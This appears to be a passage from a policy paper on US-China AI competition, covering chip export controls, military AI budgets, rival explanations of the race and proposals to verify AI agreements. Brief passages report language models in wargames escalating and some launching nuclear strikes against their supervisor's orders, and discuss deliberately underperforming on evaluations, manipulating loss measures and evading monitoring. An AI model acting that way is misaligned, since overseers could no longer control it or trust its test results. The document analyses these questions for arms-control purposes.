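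In November 2025, both governments suspended their newest measures for a year. China also suspended its country-wide ban on gallium and the other materials, but kept its ban on sales to the American military. American end uses had not become any easier to check. Zhou Mi, a Chinese trade researcher, told Global Times that a later extension of the suspension showed "goodwill and flexibility", which suggests that the suspended controls were a bargaining chip.

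### American relaxations from 2025

The United States had started to loosen some of its own rules by then. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration sorted countries into three tiers for access to AI chips and required those in the middle tier to keep chips from being diverted to China. The Trump administration said in May that it would drop this scheme, which nobody had enforced. In December, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful AI chip, to approved customers in China if the US government received a quarter of the revenue.

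Selling to approved customers means judging buyers one at a time again. But taking a share of the revenue does nothing to keep a chip away from the Chinese army. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said the head of BIS had pressed his staff to approve such sales faster. An agency worried mainly about hidden military use would be more likely to slow down.

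Kot suggests testing his theory by comparing two periods with equal hostility but different distinguishability. The years 2025 and 2026 come closer to the opposite test, in which hostility changes and distinguishability does not. Chinese companies became no easier to separate from the state, yet American controls loosened, tightened and loosened again within months. Distinguishability cannot explain those changes, though it may explain why the two governments were arguing about chips at all.

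### The dispute over distillation

In September 2026, attention moved from chips to models. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, such as an American model's answers to millions of questions. The practice is common and not illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing products.

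Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique at talks in July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have nearly caught up, but two people who know the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

Distillation is hard to recognise because a company that sells access to its model sees only a customer asking many questions, who could be doing ordinary business or copying a competitor. To treat this commercial uncertainty as a security matter, American officials have to assume that a better Chinese commercial model will also help the Chinese army. That fear is reasonable when anyone can download the model, but the same doubt about end use existed before distillation, which only lets Chinese models improve faster. The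 American companies also have a commercial reason to want their government to treat copying as a national security threat.

A month later, the United States ordered its federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI. China's commerce ministry objected strongly and said Chinese companies offered safe and reliable services, as China Economic Net's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reports.

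### The rules in late 2026

Chinese companies can use advanced chips that never enter China by renting time on them in data centres abroad, such as in Malaysia. In May 2026, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), American officials confirmed that the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies need licences to buy advanced chips. In November, they addressed renting in BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide a significant amount of compute to companies based in China. Exporters also need one to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, unless the buyer has an American parent company.

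The stated reason for the rule was that rented chips could train models for weapons design, cyber-espionage and disinformation. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry described the rule as an attempt to suppress the country's high-tech industries and as "typical economic coercion". The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

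By early December, the main rules stood as follows:

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| American licences for advanced chips going to China | In force, with some sales approved |
| American rule on companies that listed ones own | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| American rule on rented compute | In force since 19 November 2026 |
| Chinese ban on dual-use exports to the American military | In force |
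| Chinese ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and very hard materials for the United States | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Chinese controls on 16 American organisations | Suspended for two more months from 10 November 2026 |

The rule on rented compute fits the mechanism well, since an exporter is even less able to find out what a remote customer is computing than what a buyer does with a chip. But the rule has an end-use exemption that lets Chinese companies keep renting chips for commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social networks use to choose what to show people. BIS considers these systems less dangerous, so American officials have not entirely given up on separating uses.

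US export controls rely on the data centre's owner to check how customers use the chips. The owner can do this better than an exporter because it deals with the customer every day and keeps control of the machines. But a company that rents chips for a recommender system could use some of them to train a language model. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires the owner to investigate its customers, including who owns them, but a customer's ownership does not reveal what it is computing.

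## Other explanations of the AI race

American chip policy has loosened and tightened without any change in how easily officials can tell Chinese civilian buyers from military ones, so something besides uncertainty about buyers must also be driving it. Other possible causes are a struggle for primacy, the interests of companies and government departments, and the popular story that a race is under way. Some scholars deny that there is an arms race.

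### Military spending on AI

The American defence analyst Paul Scharre denies that AI competition is an arms race in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). He uses Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, in which two or more roughly comparable states increase their military spending abnormally fast at the same time, because of their rivalry and not for domestic reasons. Wallace put normal growth at 4–5% a year after inflation and growth in an arms race at over 10%, sometimes 20–25%. Scharre compares these rates with a Bloomberg Government estimate that the Pentagon's 2020 budget included $5 billion for AI research and development, about 0.7% of the total.

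AI spending was too small to produce an arms race by Wallace's measure, which is based on growth in the whole budget. AI made up 0.7% of the budget, so even doubling AI spending in a year would have added less than one percentage point to the budget's growth.

The American requests have grown a lot since then:

| Spending | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US military AI research, 2020 | $5 billion | Outside estimate |
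| US military AI and autonomy, 2026 | $13.4 billion | Requested |
| US military AI and autonomy, 2027 | $102.5 billion | Requested, mostly unlikely to pass |
| Chinese military AI, per year | At least $1.6 billion | Estimate from 2020 contracts |
| All Chinese AI investment, 2026 | $139 billion | Forecast |
| Stargate, data centres for OpenAI | $500 billion | Private plan, over several years |

CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Seeks $13.4 bn for AI and Autonomy FY 2026 Budget Request* (2025) puts the 2026 request at about 1.3% of the defence budget, with $9.4 billion of it for aerial drones. The much larger 2027 figure, from the *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) by the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon), includes $53.6 billion for drones and defences against them and $46 billion for AI computing infrastructure. The two years' categories don't match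 exactly, but taken at face value, the increase in AI and drone spending equals about 9% of the previous year's defence budget, which alone would nearly have taken the United States past Wallace's threshold.

Congress seems unlikely to provide the money. The administration wanted to approve it through reconciliation, which lets a majority party approve spending without the opposition's votes. Breaking Defense's *Here's what's at risk if the Pentagon's $350B reconciliation gambit fails* (2026) reported that several Republicans doubted in May that such a bill would pass. In October, Hegseth was still asking for $50 billion of the money for drones and robots, according to Oliverio's *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (2026). The Democrats then did well in the November elections, and Mike Rogers, the Republican who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, now says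 the full bill is "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). *Defense, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of its own spending bill, lists $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems.

Total American military spending may still grow quickly. The Senate's $1.1 trillion is about 9% above the previous year's total implied by MeriTalk's *From Golden Dome to Drones*, and about 22% above the $901 billion in The Star's *The AI race* (2026). But under Wallace's definition, rivalry must cause the growth, and Rogers wants extra money to cover a shortfall left by operations against Venezuela and Iran.

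The Chinese figure is old and only a minimum. Researchers at CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found that about 1.9% of the contracts the Chinese army published between April and November 2020 involved AI or autonomy. From these, they estimated that the army probably spent more than $1.6 billion a year on such technology. Army Recognition's *How civilian tech is powering China's army to rival the US* reports that a later CSET study covered 2,857 AI awards to 1,560 suppliers in 2023 and 2024. But many of the army's projects are quick and fairly cheap, so even thousands of awards may not add up to a large budget.

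Known government spending therefore still seems to support Scharre's conclusion, though the Pentagon has tried hard to change that.

### What a small military budget proves

Scharre knew that companies do most of the spending on AI. He argued that including their money would raise the total but make "arms race" an even worse description, since most of it does not go into weapons. This is a good argument about why people invest in AI, but a weaker one about what a rival has to fear.

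Military spending can understate an army's AI capability when other customers and investors pay for most of the development. Claude became part of the Maven targeting system, yet Anthropic's Pentagon contract was worth $200 million, about 1.5% of the 2026 request for AI and autonomy. If a model costs $10 billion to develop and an army pays $200 million to use it, the military budget covers only 2% of the development cost.

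A low figure for military spending on AI shows that armed forces are not paying for most of AI's development, which would largely continue without them, but not that they have little military AI. Counting all private investment as military would be just as misleading, since most of it pays for things like office software. Where civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart, budgets are ambiguous too.

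The Pentagon's $46 billion request was meant to replace scattered clusters of chips with a system built around government-owned infrastructure. China would have seen a much larger American military budget, but it would also have had less doubt about which data centres served the American armed forces. The Pentagon's stated reasons were efficiency and strategic advantage, so any such clarity would have been unintended.

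Scharre thinks "security dilemma" describes the competition better than "arms race". His main worry is that if one army automates its decisions to react faster, its rival will have to automate too, and both may end up with less control over a war and no advantage over each other.

### A contest for primacy

The security dilemma applies to states that would hold back if they felt safe. China and the United States may instead be competing for things they cannot both have.

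Scharre's history of the industrial revolution gives the best reason to think so, although he uses it to make a different point. In 1790, Europe and India each had about a quarter of the world's manufacturing output, and China had about a third. By 1900, Europe had 62%, China 6% and India less than 2%. By 1914, Europeans occupied or controlled more than 80% of the world's land. Much of the technology behind this change was for making cloth and moving freight. If AI has anything like the same effect, a rival's purely civilian AI threatens a country's rank, so proof that the AI is civilian would not reassure that country.

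American chip policy partly fits this explanation. Rasser and Wolf described the US government as seeing Chinese chipmaking as a risk whatever the chips were for. Before writing about the AI-security dilemma, James Johnson asked in *The End of Military-Techno Pax Americana?* why Washington saw China's progress in dual-use AI as a threat to its lead. Fear of losing a lead is a different problem from being unable to tell whether a data centre is for civilian or military use.

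The United States and China also disagree about Taiwan. China claims the island, while the Senate's bill includes $1 billion to strengthen security partnerships with Taiwan and the Philippines. That dispute would remain even if every Chinese model were accurately labeled as civilian or military.

Wanting primacy is hard to separate from wanting safety. A state may try to be the strongest because it thinks only the strongest state is safe, as Rosato's account of great powers would suggest. The explanations differ over whether such a state would stop seeking more power once it was safe, and neither the United States nor China has felt safe enough to test this. The comparison with industrialization is also a forecast. Europe's expansion took a century, and Europe took much of the land by force.

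### Companies and government departments

Most of the money in AI comes from people who expect a profit. Commercial competition can explain why a company builds data centres when its competitors do, even without a foreign threat. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from RAND and Perry World House, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage argues that commercial rivalry is already leading companies to cut corners on safety.

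Companies can also profit from the idea of a foreign threat. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, Leicht describes who gains if AI becomes a matter of national security. Established developers get a relationship with the government that start-ups cannot match, and defence contractors get steady work. He points out that *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper about how great powers might deter each other from building dangerously powerful AI, was co-written by the head of Scale AI, which had just won a military AI contract. Safety advocates have a motive too, since Republicans who won't regulate a commercial product might agree to rules for a strategic one.

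Leicht shows that these people have motives, but he doesn't identify any government decision they changed. Their interests also conflict. American chipmakers want to sell to China, while American model developers want their Chinese competitors to have fewer chips.

Pressure to protect deadlines and budgets can lead government departments to cut testing. Under pressure to keep to schedule, the programme for the V-22 Osprey, an American military aircraft, ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow effect. The effect later caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 people. Scharre uses the case to warn that a race could lead to inadequate testing of military AI. But the programme's manager blamed a funding deadline, not a foreign rival, so the case is better evidence for the bureaucratic explanation.

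### The race as a story

People may also act as if there were a race because so many people say there is one. Leicht describes how this could happen. Prominent people predict that the security services will soon take charge of AI. Policy groups want to be heard in the debate they expect, so they rewrite their proposals in terms of national security. Funding and draft laws follow, and the prediction comes closer to being true. Lupovici gives a similar account of how people construct dual-use threats.

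In early 2025, Leicht thought the evidence mostly pointed against a military takeover of AI. Defence contracts for AI were a tiny part of the budget, and President Trump had presented the Stargate project almost entirely in civilian terms. The Pentagon has since brought commercial models into targeting and asked for $46 billion of computing infrastructure. Leicht had warned of this, but it would also have happened if the predictions about AI's military value were right. He thought that value was still marginal but allowed that they might be right, and the war in Iran has made that look more likely.

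Fear of a rival's work can lead a state to arm. Germany developed chemical weapons in the First World War partly because it feared French progress with poison gas. A security dilemma also works this way, so the story is a separate cause only if it spreads at home largely regardless of what the rival is doing.

Americans often talk about the race as a sprint to a decisive breakthrough. But Hvylya's *China's defense AI experiments move faster than the Pentagon can procure* reports that CSET researchers who studied thousands of Chinese purchasing documents found an army that is "not waiting for AI breakthroughs" and is betting on small improvements. Still, purchasing documents are weak evidence of what China's leaders hope for from its AI companies.

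### What each explanation predicts

The explanations overlap, but they imply that different things would slow the competition. "Credible reassurance" here means the kind of concession Kydd described.

| Explanation | If uses became easier to tell apart | If one side offered credible reassurance | If profits fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security dilemma | Less arming against civilian AI, unless distrust is extreme | Less arming, if both are security seekers | Military programmes continue |
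| Contest for primacy | Little change, because a civilian lead also brings power | Little change, unless it settles a real dispute such as Taiwan | Governments pay to keep up |
| Companies and departments | Little change, unless separating the uses is profitable | Companies carry on; departments look for new reasons to spend | Private investment drops sharply |
| The story of a race | Little change until people notice and talk differently | A large effect if the public believes it | Could go either way |

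Vaynman and Volpe, writing in the same collection as Brundage, argue that companies could profit from separating civilian and military AI, because they could charge governments more for distinctly military AI and avoid being shut out of foreign civilian markets.

The explanation in the last row is the weakest because it fits two different results and so predicts neither. A fall in profits could end the excitement about AI, or it could lead companies to ask for public money so that China doesn't win.

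### What has happened so far

Nobody has yet made civilian and military AI much easier to tell apart, so the predictions that would best test the security dilemma remain untested. The two governments have also hardly tried to reassure each other. The export controls that both suspended in November 2025 were mostly bargaining chips, and suspending them reveals little about what either army is doing with AI.

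The relaxation of chip sales is more useful evidence of whether doubt about military use set U.S. policy. If it had, we would expect Trump to have waited for better information about the buyers, or a concession from China on military AI, before approving H200 sales in December 2025. He approved them without either. In April 2026, CSET's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (2026) used the Chinese army's purchasing documents to argue for limits, but the U.S. government kept the option of selling.

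The sales are even harder to explain as part of a contest for primacy, because a country trying to stay ahead does not normally sell its rival the means to catch up. One could argue that the sales keep Chinese companies dependent on an American supplier. That might be true, but the ban could equally have been explained as a way to stay ahead, so the argument needs independent evidence that officials allowed the sales for this reason.

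Commercial interests easily explain the sales, because Nvidia gets customers and the government gets a share. The security dilemma explains the November 2026 rule on rented compute much better than commercial interests do, since the rule costs American chipmakers business and exempts the uses that officials consider less dangerous. No single explanation accounts for both decisions, which the same administration made less than a year apart.

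Members of Congress who are reluctant to fund military AI object to how the money would be approved, which doesn't suggest that they have little fear of China. Don Bacon, a Republican who chairs a House panel on cyber policy, told Breaking Defense that he supported the spending but would rather pass it through the normal budget. A colleague who oversees defence appropriations called the programmes critical and wanted them in the normal budget for that reason. Domestic politics may therefore delay a military programme that nearly everyone involved says is necessary.

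China may soon test the prediction about profits. Radar Digital's *China doubles AI investment to US$ 139 billion* (2026) reports that investment is set to grow by 103% this year to $139 billion, while revenue from AI models is $10.7 billion, less than 8% of that. A Communist Party publication has warned about data centres that lack enough customers, and some chipmakers' shares have fallen by record amounts. This gap between spending and revenue is consistent with the commercial explanation, since investors often lose money for years on something they expect to pay off. But if Chinese investment falls and the government lets it, commerce was probably the main driver. If the government steps in to keep the data centres growing, fear or ambition must matter more, though its spending alone wouldn't show which.

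### When doubt helps a state back down

Pauly (2022), in *Deniability in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, argues that doubt about a technology's use can be useful as well as harmful. A leader who publicly gives in to foreign pressure suffers politically at home, which scholars call an audience cost. A government caught working on a nuclear bomb can avoid this if its equipment also has a civilian use. It can stop the military work and claim that the programme was always peaceful, without admitting that it gave anything up. Pauly draws on interviews and on archives from the International Atomic Energy Agency, the American government and apartheid South Africa. He concludes that nuclear inspectors may sometimes get better results by leaving such a denial unchallenged.

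The United States has kept quiet about violations for related reasons. *Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, a 2018 article, finds that the government did not disclose some countries' nuclear efforts when publicity would have shown how common cheating was or made neighbours more afraid. But silence can also hinder inspectors, who, Pauly notes, will find it harder to check a country's present programme if they know little about its past one.

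The political part of this argument also applies to AI. An army could stop using a commercial model to choose targets, and its government could keep describing the model as an ordinary business tool without having to admit the military use. In one way this is easier than with nuclear technology, because the civilian product can stay in use unchanged.

It is hard to verify that a government has given up military AI. Inspectors can weigh a country's uranium, but they can't confirm that an army has deleted its copy of a model, and an army that stopped using AI could start again the same afternoon. Doubt about whether a government is using military AI lets it back down without embarrassment, but also lets it pretend to have backed down. Few international rules prohibit military AI, so a government that is using it usually has no breach to deny. Pauly is also writing about coercion, which works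 best when one side is much stronger, and neither the United States nor China can easily force the other to give up military AI.

Deniability also does not help a state whose AI really is civilian. Such a state has no military option to give up, but its rival may still suspect that it has one.

Pauly's argument fits the chip trade better. Suppose American officials discover that a smaller country has let restricted chips pass through its ports to a military buyer. A rule covers the chips, they can be physically counted, and the country depends on American suppliers. Its government could tighten customs checks, call the missing shipments a paperwork error and keep buying chips, and Washington would have good reason not to dispute that explanation.

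## Inspections, limits and rules that could reduce suspicion

Customs officers can count missing chips, but they cannot tell from the count how the chips were used. Some proposals for reducing suspicion would let outsiders see more of how a rival uses its chips. Others would limit all advanced AI, so that states would not need to distinguish civilian from military uses, or would restrict what armed forces do without restricting the technology itself. As in past arms control, every proposal raises the questions of whether a rival could detect a violation and what else it would learn while checking.

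| Proposal | What a rival must detect | What checking would disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre inspection | Whether the declared work accounts for all the computing | Models, data and code, unless the equipment conceals them |
| Chip tracking | Where each chip is | The location and size of data centres |
| Compute cap | How many operations went into a model | A country's total computing power |
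| Capability cap | How strong each model is, including unreleased ones | How far ahead or behind a country is |
| Rule on behaviour | What an army did | Little in peacetime |
| Limit on weapons platforms | The number and type of weapons | Some details of military hardware |
| "AI cartel" | Whether armies use only the military products | Suppliers' dealings with armed forces |
| Sabotage | Whether a project is a bid for dominance | Whatever spies can steal |

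### Inspecting a data centre

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) works out how states could check rules on AI projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. Inspectors have to confirm that the owner's account of its computing is true and that it leaves nothing out, whether at known sites or hidden ones. A cheat will look for the weakest check, so strong checks elsewhere do not make up for a weak one.

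Suppose a country declares a data centre with 10,000 chips and says that a company spent 90 days there training a commercial language model. Inspectors have fitted power meters, and from the readings they estimate that each chip averaged 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the site performed roughly

10,000 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × (7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations

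The company has declared a training run of 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, which leaves a fifth of the site's computation unaccounted for. That fifth is more than two weeks' work for the whole site, so the inspectors ask about it, and the company shows them records of failed runs.

The inspectors then check the declared run, using copies of the model that the company saved at intervals during training. They choose a few intervals at random, repeat the training for those intervals on a small cluster that both countries guard, and compare the results with the saved copies. If the results match, the inspectors have good evidence that the declared data and code produced the declared model.

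The inspectors have learned how much the site computed and which model it produced, but very little about what the model is for. The data, code and skills could serve an army as well as a business. The meters would not detect someone copying the weights to a military network the next day. The company could also use the same site to fine-tune the model on photographs of missile launchers. If that took 3 × 10²³ operations, or 1% of the total, meters with a 5% margin of error would miss it.

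Baker and colleagues include restrictions on military models among the rules inspectors might check, perhaps by looking for weapons data in the training set. But they acknowledge that small-scale AI may often be enough for a narrow military task.

### Looking inside the computation

Baker and colleagues describe six verification methods: power meters, security features built into chips, taps on the cables between chips, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start soonest and might reveal a purpose that power meters cannot detect. But both depend on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are, and most of Biopreparat's scientists did not know the secret of their own programme.

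Chip features and cable taps offer the closest view. They might also let states encrypt a model so that it runs only on monitored chips, which would make copying it to a military network much harder. But the chip features require each country to trust hardware that a rival may have tampered with, and the strongest taps need redesigned equipment. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around all of the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress.

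A tap that captures everything would also expose an army's questions and a company's trade secrets. The proposed solution is equipment that analyses the data privately and reports only whether the owner has complied. In Coe and Vaynman's model, inspections of that kind would always allow an agreement, so this research addresses the right problem. But someone would still have to write a rule for the equipment to apply, and it would have to distinguish planning deliveries for a supermarket from planning deliveries for a brigade. Human inspectors could not examine the doubtful cases without seeing the data the equipment was meant to keep private.

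Nuclear inspectors had an easier task. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors told the two apart with a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads. No physical measurement shows whether a model is choosing targets. Researchers are developing methods to work out what happens inside models, but Fujimoto and Benz judge that these methods do not yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept.

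Much of the evidence from an inspection may stay secret even when an AI company cooperates. The nonprofit evaluator METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says it could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. A foreign government relying on a similar inspection would receive the conclusions without most of the evidence behind them, from inspectors who were unsure how to interpret much of it.

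Companies can also publish figures voluntarily. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how they allocate their compute. These figures could show how fast a company is developing AI, but they wouldn't identify its military customers, which a rival worried about Maven would want to know.

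### Tracking chips

Inspecting declared sites does little good if a country has undeclared ones. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want governments to monitor shipments of AI chips, keep inventories, and add features that reveal a chip's location. They also want proof that owners have retired obsolete chips. Their main aim is to keep advanced chips from terrorists and small hostile states, but the same records would make it harder for a large country to hide a data centre.

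Tracking chips discloses less than inspection because nobody has to look at a model or its data, but it also reveals less about how the chips are used. A chip registered to a warehouse in Malaysia may be there while a foreign army uses it over the internet.

Baker and colleagues hope that checks on how buyers use exported chips could replace some of the country-wide bans on sales. American companies would then earn more, and civilian buyers would get their chips. Such checks could work well for a rule about the size of a training run. But they would have to recognise military use to enforce the rule Washington originally wanted, which separated civilian from military buyers.

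### Capping compute

A cap on the compute used to train a model would let inspectors rely on what they can measure best. It would apply equally to a hospital's model and an army's, so nobody would have to decide whether a model was civilian or military.

Most discussions use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which California and New York use in their laws to decide which developers have extra safety duties. The 10,000-chip data centre in the example would take about 290 days to reach it. In early December 2026, however, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than this. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the disclosure, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. He thinks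 a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single training run exceeding the threshold.

A cap at that level would therefore not have restricted most of the year's Claude models. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic has argued since June for a lower regulatory threshold of 10²⁵ operations, which it expects to affect its own models more than most competitors'. But any fixed cap becomes less restrictive as training methods improve. If the operations needed for a given capability fell to a third of the previous year's number each year, then after two years a cap of 10²⁵ would allow a model as capable as one that originally needed 9 × 10²⁵.

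Lower caps also give inspectors more places to search. It would take 3,000 of the chips in the example a little over three months to perform 10²⁵ operations. That is barely within the scale that Baker and colleagues designed their methods for, and if the chips were five times as fast, 600 would be enough. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) worries that this undermines agreements that depend on watching large clusters. A commenter points out that Anthropic said "most" models, so its largest may well have used more. Both can be right, since an army may not need the largest model.

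A cap on each training run also leaves out the compute that companies use for experiments. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would instead limit all the compute that a company uses to improve AI. They would exempt some safety research and product development, so inspectors would again have to separate one use of compute from another. Westover and Sheffield recognize this and would rather count too much work as capability research than too little. The simplest rule they consider, which counts everything an AI company does, would be the easiest to enforce but would leave no exempt compute for safety research.

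### Capping capability by perplexity

If compute is a poor guide to how strong a model is, states could try to limit strength directly. In late 2026, the leading American companies began arguing about how to measure a model's strength. They were worried about losing control of AI, but a limit that every country accepted could also reassure China.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For each token (a word or part of one) in a test passage, the model gives a probability *p* to the token that actually comes next. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. If the probability is always one quarter, the loss is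 1.39 and the perplexity is 4.

Pachocki wanted developers to commit to "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and to cross each one only when they could understand and monitor AI well enough. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes him as expecting new "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's test, though he did not know what they would be.

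OpenAI may soon reach a pretraining loss of 0.70. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the company's loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since. An unreleased OpenAI model had reached 0.732 by November. If the faster trend continued, the company would reach 0.70 about two and a half months later, leaving governments very little time to negotiate.

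On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, backed the idea. They said OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, than surrender human control. They also wanted proof of adequate safeguards before a company passed each limit. They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

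### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied on 4 December. He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own losses, but he saw three problems with using loss as the basis for a limit. The most important is that companies measure it after pretraining. A second stage, reinforcement learning, rewards a model for good answers and can make it far more capable without changing the pretraining loss. 机器之心 gives the figures that Kaplan used for OpenAI's older models, with scores from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests:

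| Model | Pretraining loss (lower means better prediction) | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was the stronger model.

Kaplan also thinks pretraining loss would be easy to manipulate. A developer could change how it ends pretraining, or train partly toward a different goal, to make the loss look worse without making the finished product worse. Customers do not buy a model for its pretraining loss, so this would hardly hurt the developer's business. Scoring badly on a broad capability index would hurt it more, because the company would have to sell a worse product or lie. That safeguard depends on having customers, though, and an army with its own model could deliberately do badly on the inspectors' test and use the full model in private.

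His remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. In Anthropic's tests of four recent models, the ones with stronger pretraining misbehaved less. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, partly because the best-behaved model was also the most likely to notice it was being tested.

Companies also divide text into tokens differently, which makes their losses hard to compare. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models each give a word a probability of one eighth. One model treats the word as a single token, so its loss is 2.08 per token. The other splits it into three tokens and gives each a probability of one half, so its loss is 0.69 per token, although the two predictions are equally good. Measuring loss per character would fix this.

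Choosing the test passage is harder. OpenAI used its own code, which it will not want to give to a competitor, let alone to China. The passage also has to stay secret, because a company could train its model on a published one. Inspectors could run a secret test on a guarded cluster and report only the score, which would disclose very little about the model. But a rival could still learn from the score how far ahead or behind the country was. Pachocki accepted that risk when he published OpenAI's figures, but a government that was behind, or secretly ahead, might not accept it.

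Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add broader tests of finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research. He would also rely on outside evaluators working within the companies, where they could test models before release. These additions better describe what a model can do, but each extra measure gives two rival governments something more to dispute.

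### What a general limit costs

A limit on all advanced AI meant to restrain armies also restricts civilian uses. Similarly, if two neighbouring countries agreed never to build a railway that could carry more than a certain weight, they would limit grain trains as much as troop trains. How much civilians lose depends on where the limit is set. If future models would speed up medical research, a cap delays that research in every country that keeps to it.

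A cap at today's frontier would also not restrict existing military AI. The Maven targeting system began using Claude in late 2024, when models were well below any limit now under discussion. A cap low enough to prevent that kind of use would forbid models that millions of businesses already rely on. A cap at today's frontier could still calm fears about future AI, and those fears may be the larger part of the problem.

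### Rules about behaviour

Vaynman and Volpe recommend regulating what states do with AI, because they expect limits on the technology itself to fail. The United States took a step in this direction in 2023, when it launched a Political Declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy. The declaration calls on armed forces to test their systems properly, keep senior officials involved, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. More than 50 states had endorsed it by 2024, but China and Russia had not. It is not legally binding and does not provide for inspections. At a summit on military AI in Spain in February 2026, about a third of the countries attending signed a further set of principles, but the United States and China did not.

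The United States and China have agreed on one narrower point, that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed this in November 2024, but in a statement rather than a treaty, and Biden left office two months later.

Rules like these can be applied without judging whether a data centre or a model is civilian. But a breach may be discovered only after it has done harm. If a government secretly let a computer decide when to launch nuclear weapons, its rivals would probably find out through spies or when the weapons were launched. Even after the harm, the facts can be hard to establish. Months after the strike on the school in Minab, outsiders still did not know what part AI had played or how carefully people had checked the target.

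A rule that keeps humans in charge of nuclear weapons may not need much enforcement, because leaders have their own reasons to follow it. Fujimoto and Benz describe experiments in which language models played national leaders. In one study, all five models tended to escalate, and a few runs ended in nuclear attacks. In another study, of 12 newer models, some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. A government that read those results would want a human in charge whatever its rival did. But its rival would then learn little from a promise to keep one there.

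Horowitz's incidents agreement, which is still only a proposal, suits this approach better. He models it on the 1972 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union told their ships to keep a safe distance, signal their intentions and not simulate attacks on each other. A similar agreement could set rules for drones that would be the same whether a drone was counting fish or looking for submarines. It might have helped in the 2016 dispute over the American underwater drone that China seized.

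Breaches of the incidents agreement would happen in the open and mostly do little damage. A navy that saw a drone come too close could complain the same week and respond more strictly if it happened again. By contrast, nobody can learn from repeated small breaches of a promise about nuclear launch. However, the agreement would cover only encounters between machines, so neither side would learn from it what its rival was building.

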